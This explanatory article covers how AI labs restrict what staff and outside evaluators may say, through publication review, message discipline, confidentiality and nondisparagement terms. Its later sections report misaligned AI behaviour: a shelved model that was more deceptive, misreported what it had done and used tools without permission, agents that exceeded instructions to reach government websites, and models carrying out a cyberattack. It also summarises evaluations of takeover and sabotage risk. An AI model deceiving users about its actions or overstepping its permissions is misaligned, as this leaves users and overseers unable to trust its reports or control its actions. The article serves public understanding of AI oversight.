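# Speech restrictions on AI lab staff: communications review, message discipline and nondisparagement agreements

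## What AI companies restrict, and why

Companies that build advanced AI limit what their staff may say about it in public in four main ways. Publication review requires staff to get the company's approval before releasing a paper, talk or post. Message discipline means that everyone who speaks for the company uses agreed points and avoids others. A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids sharing the company's non-public information. A nondisparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even if the criticism is true and based on public information.

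Banks and drug companies restrict what their staff say in much the same way. The practice attracts more attention at AI companies because their own leaders have warned that the technology could go catastrophically wrong, and many of the people best placed to judge that danger work at these companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", as quoted in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how AI companies should decide what to share.

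The main companies, usually called labs in the field, are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory; and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Their safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities and try to make them behave safely, so they are the staff most likely to have alarming results. Other technical staff train the models and build products on them. Communications teams deal with journalists and write announcements, while legal teams check that documents don't breach contracts or reveal secrets. The restrictions also apply to people who are not employees. Former staff can still be bound by their contracts after they leave, and outside evaluators often have to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) before a lab will share useful information with them.

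### One researcher, four restrictions

Suppose a safety researcher thinks that her employer released a model too early.

She has test results that back her up and wants to publish them. Under publication review, she must first send the draft to colleagues who can approve it, ask for cuts or hold it back. The wait can be long. Fortune (2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. If she posts the results without review, she also breaks her confidentiality agreement, because the results are non-public and review is in effect how a company exempts a particular document from its NDA.

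Meta tells staff in its code of conduct, *Innovating & Operating Responsibly* (2026), to send press inquiries about its business to the press office and not to present themselves as its representatives. Google asks staff not to give the impression that they speak for the company without permission, and to check with a manager and Corporate Communications before accepting a speaking engagement on its behalf. Under Google's wording, sharing a personal opinion that reveals no secrets is not clearly a breach, though Google wants staff to consult two further policies before any external communication. An employee whom the press office puts forward for an interview is also subject to message discipline. She will have agreed points to make and an agreed answer to questions such as whether a release came too soon, even if her own answer would be different.

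She also has an internal memo in which a manager admits that the testing was rushed. The confidentiality agreement bars her from quoting any of it. Companies apply this rule broadly. Meta counts its leaders' posts on the internal network as confidential, asks staff to assume information is confidential if they are unsure, and treats accidental sharing as a leak. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) lists media leaks among its examples of misconduct. Meta fired about 20 employees in early 2025 for leaking confidential information, according to *Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information* (Shibu, 2025). Both companies allow staff to report to government agencies.

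A year later, after leaving the company, she writes an essay arguing that the release was premature, using only the company's published test reports and some newspaper stories. No reviewer has to approve it, she speaks only for herself, and it contains nothing confidential. Only a nondisparagement clause she has signed can stop her. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to agree to such clauses. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), DeepMind staff were protesting against similar lifelong terms in November 2026, although Google says it does not apply them to former employees.

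The boundaries are less clear for outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under an NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the write-up. METR (2026) describes an informal understanding that the review was a check for confidential material. The review did not change METR's conclusions or tone, and METR may freely publish the parts that rest only on public information. Sato, a METR staff member, gave a similar account of an earlier report on GPT-5. METR cut details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report from that earlier report.

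Those edits are light, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public facts, and METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. An ordinary confidentiality term gave OpenAI that right without a ban on criticism, because an opinion about a model's dangers often cannot be supported without private facts.

### Equity and the price of refusing

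A nondisparagement clause binds only someone who agrees to it, so its effect depends a lot on what she would lose by refusing, which at an AI lab can be a great deal of money.

Labs pay staff partly in equity, meaning ownership in the company. An employee normally earns it in instalments on an agreed schedule, and the part she has already earned is her vested equity. If a grant vests evenly over four years and she leaves after three, three quarters of it has vested and she normally forfeits the rest.

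For years OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units (PPUs), which are claims on future profits. Another start-up would have given them stock options or restricted stock units (promises of shares once the holder meets certain conditions). Sherwood News traces the arrangement to OpenAI's unusual corporate structure, in which investors in a for-profit subsidiary got a right to share its profits instead of owning OpenAI itself. Until those profits arrive, a holder who wants cash has to find a buyer. Newer grants at OpenAI are restricted stock units, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a leaflet from the wealth adviser Aspiriant.

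Finding a buyer is hard because a private company's equity does not trade on an exchange. Holders usually sell through a tender offer, which is an organised sale. Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, describe one that took OpenAI months to negotiate, in which investors bought employees' profit units. In December 2024 Fortune (2024) reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank would pay $210 a share to roughly 400 current and former OpenAI employees, and that only people who had received their units more than two years earlier could take part. The sums have grown since. Negi, in *OpenAI Tender Offer Explained*, cites Reuters for a sale in October 2025 at which more than 600 people sold about $6.6 billion of stock, close to $11 million each on average. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each.

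People with vested equity in a private lab still depend on the lab, which writes the rules on what they keep if they leave and has a say in who can sell.

Nondisparagement clauses are routine in American layoffs. Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren't gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* (2023) quotes Amy Spurling, who runs an HR software company, saying she has never seen a release agreement without one. In a release, the departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer in exchange for severance. Spurling notes that the company has to offer something to get the signature. An employee who refuses to sign forgoes only that additional money, but if a lab ties the clause to vested equity, she risks losing money she has already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, faced this choice in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million to keep his right to criticise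 the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).

A stock market listing weakens this control. Anthropic completed its listing in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), when its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity between them (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*). Once they are free to sell the rest, they no longer need an invitation to a tender offer. Owning shares can still discourage employees from criticizing the company, even without a contract, because criticism that lowers the share price also reduces their own savings.

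### The companies' reasons

The most obvious reason is competition. Google warns staff that a premature leak can hurt a product launch and wipe out a competitive advantage. A short AI research paper can contain much of a method's value. Wasil and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which showed how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data. They think its release may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models.

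AI companies also restrict information to prevent misuse and protect national security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, lets the company redact parts of its public risk reports if someone could use the information to cause harm, or if export controls or national security rules apply. When OpenAI (2026) announced its revised Raising Concerns Policy, it cited national security as a reason for requiring current and former employees to keep trade secrets confidential.

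Wasil and colleagues also argue that publishing a finding is irreversible, whereas a lab that withholds one can still publish it later. They argue that openness most helps the least careful developers, who can use the published methods without taking the same care. They accept that secrecy also harms safety, since outside researchers cannot find flaws in work they cannot see.

Companies also restrict speech to limit their legal exposure. Meta tells staff that leaks can bring liability and lawsuits and put colleagues in danger. It also says leaks make it harder for a company to share information with its own employees. Anthropic, for example, promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, and it would struggle to keep that promise if any of them could post the reports online.

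The remaining worry is that people will mistake an employee's opinion for the company's. If a researcher says on a podcast that the next model frightens her, a headline may report that her employer fears it. Google's rule against seeming to speak for the company is meant to prevent this, and it seems fair. A statement that the views are her own prevents much of the same confusion.

These are good reasons for confidentiality, but they do very little to justify a ban on criticism. The former researcher's essay contains no trade secrets or instructions for misuse, and nobody would mistake a former employee for a company spokesperson. The remaining reasons are mostly the company's reputation and its wish to end a dispute cleanly. A company could reply that readers give a former insider more weight than her public evidence deserves, because they assume she knows something worse, and that it cannot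 answer her without disclosing its own secrets. This argument has some merit, but it explains why a company would want her silence better than it explains why anyone else should accept it. Shen (2024), an employment lawyer writing about workplaces in general, objects that nondisparagement clauses too often stop people from speaking truthfully about problems that have festered.

The labs' written policies are fairly close to what their critics ask for. Anthropic has committed not to use nondisparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public, and it promises that no such clause will stop them from disclosing that the clause exists. It makes no such commitment about criticism on other subjects. OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, but its protections mainly cover concerns that staff take to the company or the authorities, rather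 than those they publish, for example in a newspaper essay. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to TechRepublic, they asked for a culture of open criticism with allowances for trade secrets.

The harder dispute is over how much counts as confidential. The same signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (quoted in Sayidali et al.). If leaders' posts, internal discussions and test results are all confidential, a researcher may be allowed to call a release reckless but not to explain why. Anthropic plans a narrower rule for the outside reviewers of its risk reports. It would forbid them from disclosing matters such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but let them publish everything else, including complaints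 about Anthropic.

### Hiding beliefs or changing them

All of these limits apply to what the researcher may say, but it is less clear whether they also change what she thinks. She may go on believing that the model came out too early and keep it to herself. In that case, her view should appear wherever the limits do not reach, for instance in an anonymous survey or in her essay once she has left. But she may also spend years giving the agreed answer, among colleagues who give it too, and come to believe it. Lifting every restriction would then reveal no hidden dissent, and outsiders could not tell her sincere agreement from agreement she had reached on the evidence.

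## Approval of papers, talks and posts before release

A research paper from an AI company lists its authors but doesn't show which sentences the company asked for. Occasionally a journalist obtains a draft or an internal email, and outsiders can compare what the researchers first wrote with what was published. The most detailed comparison dates from 2020, when reviewers at Google did much more than remove secrets.

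### How a draft moves through review

Google already checked its researchers' papers for trade secrets and similar problems, and in 2020 it added a "sensitive topics" review, Dave and Dastin reported in Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). They relied on internal communications and interviews with researchers. Three current employees told them the policy began in June.

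Under the new procedure, Google researchers had to consult the company's legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on a listed topic. The list included face analysis, sentiment analysis (software that infers people's feelings or attitudes) and the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. It also covered dozens of less obvious subjects, including the oil industry, China, COVID-19, insurance and religion, as well as any study of bias in Google's own services. Google told research staff that seemingly harmless projects could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

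The reputational ground is the hardest to justify. A lawyer can point to a sentence that breaks a contract, but a public relations officer can mostly advise on how a finding will look, which has no bearing on whether it is true. Because the consultation came so early, a project that a researcher dropped at that stage would leave no draft to compare.

A finished paper then went through the standard review, and for some projects managers stepped in again at a late stage. Authors could argue their case, and researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about one paper. Dave and Dastin describe this sort of bargaining with the employer but no panel to which an author could appeal.

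Personal social media posts are less restricted, at least in written policy, because the Google and Meta codes of conduct mainly cover secrets and who may speak for the company.

Researchers can lose their jobs for going around company procedures. In October 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had handled sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The breach OpenAI described may not have involved an unapproved publication, but an author who posts confidential results without clearance runs the same risk.

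### What Google's reviewers changed

In at least three cases in 2020, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The clearest case involved a paper on recommender systems, which choose what to show people on services such as YouTube. The draft raised concerns that these systems can promote disinformation, produce unfair results, offer too little diversity of content and lead to political polarisation. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges.

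The authors then removed every reference to Google products. The published version, *What are you optimizing for?*, says the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

The two versions don't strictly contradict each other, because the same software can do good or harm depending on how its makers tune it. But nothing in the passage about harms looks like a trade secret. A policymaker who read only the published paper would have come away with a more favorable view of the technology than the earlier version gave, and couldn't have known that the account had changed.

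Researchers writing a paper on language models found that AI can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. A person familiar with the draft told Dave and Dastin that it described how this could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. The researchers removed the discussion of legal risks after company reviews, and Google published the rest.

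There is a decent case for that edit. Computer scientists are not lawyers, and a company's own statement that its methods may be illegal helps anyone who wants to sue it. A reader who has the technical finding can still ask a lawyer whether the methods are legal. The edit to the recommender paper, however, changed the description of what the technology does, which a reader can't easily correct.

The evidence is weaker for a third paper, about AI for understanding a foreign language. A single source said company reviewers had asked the authors to soften a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. In the published version, the authors say they used Google Translate and, separately, that their method included fixing inaccurate translations, so an attentive reader can still infer that Google Translate made mistakes.

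Google declined to comment on the Reuters story. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, had said that month that Google's researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year, among more than 1,000 projects. Three papers is a small number by comparison, but these are only the ones that sources brought to journalists. Four staff researchers believed that Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of the technology's harms. One of them, senior scientist Margaret Mitchell, said it was becoming a serious problem of censorship if Google blocked appropriate research for reasons that good peer review would not accept.

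Mitchell led a 12-person AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru, whose exit in December 2020 turned publication review into a public dispute. Google had ordered Gebru not to publish research arguing that AI systems mimicking human language could disadvantage marginalised groups. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned the order, while Google says it accepted her resignation and sped up her departure. Dean complained that the paper dwelt on potential harms and ignored efforts to reduce them.

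An outside referee might well make the same complaint but would normally ask for a few more paragraphs, whereas a company reviewer can stop the paper and works for a firm with a commercial interest in the technology being criticized. Dave and Dastin could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive topics review. Dean said that Google was improving its review process and accepted that too many checks can become cumbersome.

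### Papers held back from competitors

By 2025 competition had become a more prominent reason for holding papers back. That April, the Financial Times reported on Google DeepMind's stricter rules, including the six-month embargo, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers also needed several approvals before publishing, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers were never published, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

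The Transformer illustrates the companies' competitive argument for embargoing new methods. Google researchers published this neural network design in 2017, and it became the basis of OpenAI's GPT models. Google seems to have learned from that experience. One current DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company releasing the paper for general use now, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. But the chief executive of Iris.ai, a European AI startup, warned that the new rules would stifle innovation.

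The competitive argument doesn't apply to every paper that DeepMind reportedly stopped. Researchers said that it held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Such a result is mostly embarrassing and gives competitors little to copy. DeepMind also reportedly held back research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A short delay might be responsible in that case, to let OpenAI fix a flaw before attackers used it, but people who rely on the model need to hear about the flaw eventually.

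AI models can improve substantially during a six-month embargo. METR measures models by the length of task they can complete half the time, with length defined as how long a human expert takes. In a November 2025 evaluation, METR described a long-run trend in which this length doubled every seven months and a more recent one in which it doubled every four. At those rates, the best models at the end of the embargo would handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as at the start. If the embargo were ever applied to a safety finding, the warning could easily arrive after the model was no longer in use.

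Meta similarly added a further review in 2025 for papers from FAIR, its Fundamental AI Research lab, according to two people who spoke to The Information. Meta had been pushing FAIR to contribute to its products and to spend less time sharing research that could help competitors.

Some FAIR researchers saw the extra review as a loss of freedom. That September, Yann LeCun, who co-founded the lab in 2013, was bothered enough to tell colleagues that perhaps he should quit as its chief scientist. Their complaint was about whether they could share their work, not about reviewers rewriting its conclusions.

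### OpenAI's research on jobs

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on a December 2025 Wired story. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI.

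OpenAI had reportedly become more guarded about negative findings, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Wired reported, based on four sources, that at least two members of the economics team quit over the issue, according to Futurism's *Closed Book*.

Shortly after Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent a memo arguing that the company should build solutions and not only publish research on hard subjects. He has a point that a company that disrupts people's work owes them more than a paper about it, but OpenAI can publish research on a problem while people work on the solution. If it waited until it had a solution to offer, it would hold back findings about problems nobody has solved yet.

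The evidence about OpenAI is weaker than the evidence about Google. It consists of people's accounts of limits and frustration, with no draft to compare with a published version. OpenAI has also continued to publish about jobs. *The AI jobs transition framework* warns against both overstating the immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. It promises to share data widely and calls the transition a force that OpenAI can shape as well as observe, which is close to Kwon's position.

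OpenAI now also brings in outside economists, including Annie Liang of Northwestern University, to work part-time on the team and lead their own work. This is a better response to Cunningham than the memo, provided the visiting economists can publish results OpenAI dislikes.

Cunningham moved to METR, where he joined an organisation that has had its own dealings with OpenAI's reviewers.

### When outsiders need approval

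Before the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR had to submit other reports to OpenAI for review, including one on GPT-5 in 2025 and one on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The latter report carries the notice "OpenAI's comms and legal team required review and approval of this post." Sato thought the review of the GPT-5 report was reasonable because METR had not intended the report as formal oversight.

Even a review that only removes secrets can take out a step the reader needs. For example, in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR concluded that OpenAI's models were very unlikely to enable an AI takeover over the following six months if progress stayed on trend. It relied partly on a forecast that the models would still fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert over 20 hours.

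METR listed five assumptions behind its assessment and summarized what OpenAI had told it about each. Four of the summaries are substantive; in one, for instance, OpenAI asserted that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. On the fifth assumption, that METR's reasoning about the 20-hour limit was sound, METR reported only that OpenAI had shared confidential information. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of facts they can't see, and METR relied on OpenAI for those facts because it had not independently verified any of OpenAI's statements.

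Confidential information at Anthropic also left a gap in METR's published review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its AI models. METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that the assessment would rely on, but METR (2025) said it could not currently publish the answers.

Anthropic had a much broader power over a later review, a general right to veto publication. In February 2026 the company had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with that conclusion but finds the company's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and the most reassuring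 answer respondents could choose was a probability below 50%.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and two final versions on April 27. One assessed the risk report as it then stood, and the other allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic redacted nothing and left the criticism in.

Anthropic also corrected its own account during the exchange. It had written that none of the survey's participants believed the model met the threshold, but then told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to make this clear.

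Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This was a useful safeguard, because if Anthropic had vetoed METR's review, people would have noticed that it never appeared. But METR agreed with Anthropic on the most important point, and the arrangement would face a harder test if an evaluator concluded that the risk was high. METR wants companies to give up the general veto and keep only the right to redact.

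METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR described other weaknesses in the terms in a footnote. Any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, before it approved the release of its information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so it did not disclose the removal of some interesting supporting details. On its own initiative, METR also sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not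 to invite comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on good relations with them.

Each of those choices is defensible, and few organisations would have admitted to them. But they mean that a company can influence the tone of a report it has no right to approve. An evaluator who wants future access has a reason to be polite, and a staff researcher has a stronger reason because the company pays their salary.

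In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In private both companies were asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). They still wanted strict control as of October 5, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

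The companies worried particularly about embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab and could carry its secrets to a rival. Proposals included having lab employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. These measures guard against leaks without changing the report, so they are easier to defend than requiring approval of the text. However, staff may speak less frankly to an evaluator when a company observer is present.

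Anthropic replied that the account did not apply to all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. This puts the tightest control on the firms with the least experience of standing up to a lab. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. According to Stan, it usually removes secret details, and evaluators may tell readers when it has made large cuts.

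OpenAI's position doesn't settle the matter, because secrets and conclusions are often hard to separate. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, and the overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. A new training method, for example, might be both a valuable secret and the main reason to expect a more dangerous model. Letting an evaluator say that the company removed something important is an improvement, because readers at least learn that part of the argument is missing.

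Giving auditors more access to non-public information makes this problem worse, because the company can then claim a right to check more of their reports. Yet AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues that credible audits require deep and secure access to such information.

AVERI endorsed an Illinois bill, SB 315, that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From January 2028, the law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If the developers write the summaries themselves, they could still put an auditor's criticism in their own words.

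## Agreed language about releases and risk

In message discipline, a company decides what its staff will say about a new model or a danger and gives them the wording. This happens earlier than publication review, which starts with something a researcher has already written. Message discipline doesn't involve cutting text, so journalists have no draft to compare with the final version. They can compare what speakers said at different times, and occasionally someone leaks a planning document.

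### How a company coordinates a message

Large companies all follow roughly the same routine. Executives decide to release a product, delay it or drop it. Communications staff then write a page or two of talking points, along with answers to the awkward questions journalists will probably ask. Lawyers check the wording, and technical staff check that it is true. The company chooses speakers, often an executive and someone with technical standing, and rehearses them. It also decides when to announce the news and whether to give it to one outlet early. It tells other employees when they may post about the news and which words to avoid.

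If an interviewer asks the researcher from the earlier example whether the release came too soon, her agreed answer might be that the company tested this model more thoroughly than any before it. That could be true, but it doesn't answer the question, because the earlier models may have had very little testing.

Outsiders could see several of these steps when OpenAI prepared the public for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. On August 7 the company told one outlet first that it "cannot rule out" that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, and that it would expand safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presented that finding together with an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 1 Fortune (2026) quoted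 a spokesperson who blamed the delay on a pause after that incident and on extra time spent making the launch safe. The model came out two days later with a very different message, as the headline of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) records. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

OpenAI was fairly forthcoming in volunteering that it couldn't rule out a critical capability, but its choice of words softened the story. It wrote of an "incident" and of "pacing" its development, a word that suggests a comfortable speed rather than an emergency stop. Fortune called the same event a hack and a cyberattack. It reported that OpenAI's own models had carried out the attack, that the company took a week to find out, and that it then stopped training new models for two weeks.

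### Google's list of words to avoid

The best-documented guidance on vocabulary at a company with an AI lab is about competition, not AI risk. In *To Head Off Regulators, Google Makes Certain Words Taboo* (2020), published by the news site The Markup, Adrianne Jeffries described internal training documents in which Google advised employees to replace the word "market" with "industry", "space" or "area". Google also discouraged the terms "barriers to entry" and "network effects", as well as talk of crushing or killing rivals. It told staff to assume that every document would become public.

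Google's spokesperson called this standard competition-law training, the kind most large companies give. That's fair, and there is a decent reason for the training. "Market" has a technical meaning in antitrust law, so an engineer who boasts in an email that Google dominates a market is making a legal claim he isn't qualified to make. Prosecutors may quote the email against the company years later.

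The training also seems to have worked. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and wrote in his opinion that the company had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". He could still reach his conclusion from contracts, market data and testimony. An outsider trying to judge whether an AI model is dangerous has much less evidence, and often depends on what the developer's staff wrote about it. If a lab taught its safety researchers to write "unexpected behaviour" where they would otherwise write "deception", even a complete set of leaked emails would make the model look safer than the researchers thought it was.

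### GPT-2, ChatGPT and Helen Toner's paper

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, but declined to release the full version, citing the danger that people would use it to produce spam, fake news and impersonations. It released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

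Many machine learning researchers thought this was a publicity stunt. Some argued that the model was too weak to be a threat, and that if it was dangerous, OpenAI should not have announced it while preventing others from examining it. Karen Hao described the backlash in MIT Technology Review's *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world* (2020) and obtained an internal document on how OpenAI should handle such reactions. According to the document, OpenAI needed researchers' support if it wanted to influence government policy. It should therefore treat the machine learning community as a "comms stakeholder" and change its tone so as to "only antagonize them when we intentionally choose to".

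The document shows that OpenAI saw its tone towards other scientists as something to plan for effect. A researcher who later heard an OpenAI colleague sound modest or alarmed about a model had less reason to take the tone as that colleague's own reaction to the results. The document doesn't show that anybody at OpenAI lied about GPT-2. The staged release had a reasonable justification, since publication is irreversible, and plenty of organisations try not to annoy people whose support they need.

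OpenAI took almost the opposite approach with ChatGPT in November 2022. Its leaders described the launch to staff as a "low-key research preview", according to Hao and Charlie Warzel's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (The Atlantic, 2023). Some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users in five days.

The phrase may have been sincere. If even the most optimistic guess in the pool was too low by a factor of ten, then hardly anyone inside expected a sensation. But a modest label also makes a launch seem to need less scrutiny. Hao and Warzel write that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realise that the launch had happened. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, later said that the board learned about it on Twitter.

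Toner was soon in a dispute over her own words. In October 2023 she, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology about costly signals. These are statements or actions that outsiders can believe because they would be damaging for someone who didn't mean them. Holding back a finished product, for example, costs a company revenue, which a promise to be careful does not. The paper credited Anthropic with sending such a signal by delaying its Claude chatbot, and contrasted the delay with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off among competitors.

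Altman complained to Toner about the paper and then wrote to colleagues about it, according to The New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023). He thought the paper was damaging at a time when the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating OpenAI, and he wrote that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". Toner defended it as an academic paper. The following month the board, including Toner, dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and she left the board. The quarrel over the paper was one of several between them.

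Altman was right that readers give a director's criticism extra weight, and a regulator might well have cited it. An ordinary company would also expect its directors to raise complaints in the boardroom first. But OpenAI's board existed to supervise him on behalf of a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, and her criticism rested on public events. If even a director has to keep to the company's account of its releases, a staff researcher can't expect much freedom to contradict it.

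### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI sent a costly signal of its own in September 2026, when it gave up a planned release. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to launch in October (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI confirmed the decision after the story appeared (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

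The accounts differ first on what had happened. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future, more capable models instead. Beaumont (2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*) wrote for the Associated Press that OpenAI had said it was delaying the model. A delay means the same model is coming later, perhaps after repairs, while Zeff's version means OpenAI had abandoned it, which is a more serious verdict on the model.

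They also differ in how bad the problem sounds. OpenAI told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In Beaumont's account, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers might want persistence, so this sounds like a good quality that had gone slightly too far.

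According to Zeff's more specific report, GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, and didn't always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. The two faults are more worrying together, because users can't easily correct an unauthorised action that the model doesn't report. "Didn't quite" suggests that the model was almost good enough, which is hard to reconcile with a decline from the previous model.

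Zeff's details, though, came from an interview with Jain, the senior safety official who spoke for OpenAI on the subject, so the newspaper was not exposing something the company had concealed. Jain admitted specific faults and, Ray reports, also told other media about the deception. The company's phrasing mostly affected which words spread most widely. The mild line appeared in Ray's headline and in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, and many people read only the headline.

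Headlines can also overstate a model's misbehavior. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, wrote that the model had "lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission". "Lied" is a defensible summary of what Jain described, but "cheated" goes beyond it. A communications officer could reasonably cite that headline as her reason for preferring to choose the words herself.

The announcement came at a good time for OpenAI. Beaumont notes that Altman was to address the company's developer conference the next day, and that OpenAI's president was expected at a White House meeting on AI. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites. News of a cancelled release would help a company that wanted to look responsible in Washington. Still, the launch was only days or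 weeks away, so OpenAI had to announce something around then regardless of these events.

Beaumont attributes the concerns to researchers but quotes only Jain, who may well have represented them faithfully. But a researcher who had run the tests could have said how often the model deceived people, how much worse it had become, and whether anyone had argued for releasing it anyway. "The bar" has no number attached, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to a model it needed more badly.

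Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be making it. Because OpenAI made the decision, only its staff know the reasons, and the public has to rely on the company's explanation. A regulator would probably have had to publish its reasons.

### What DeepMind staff could say about extinction

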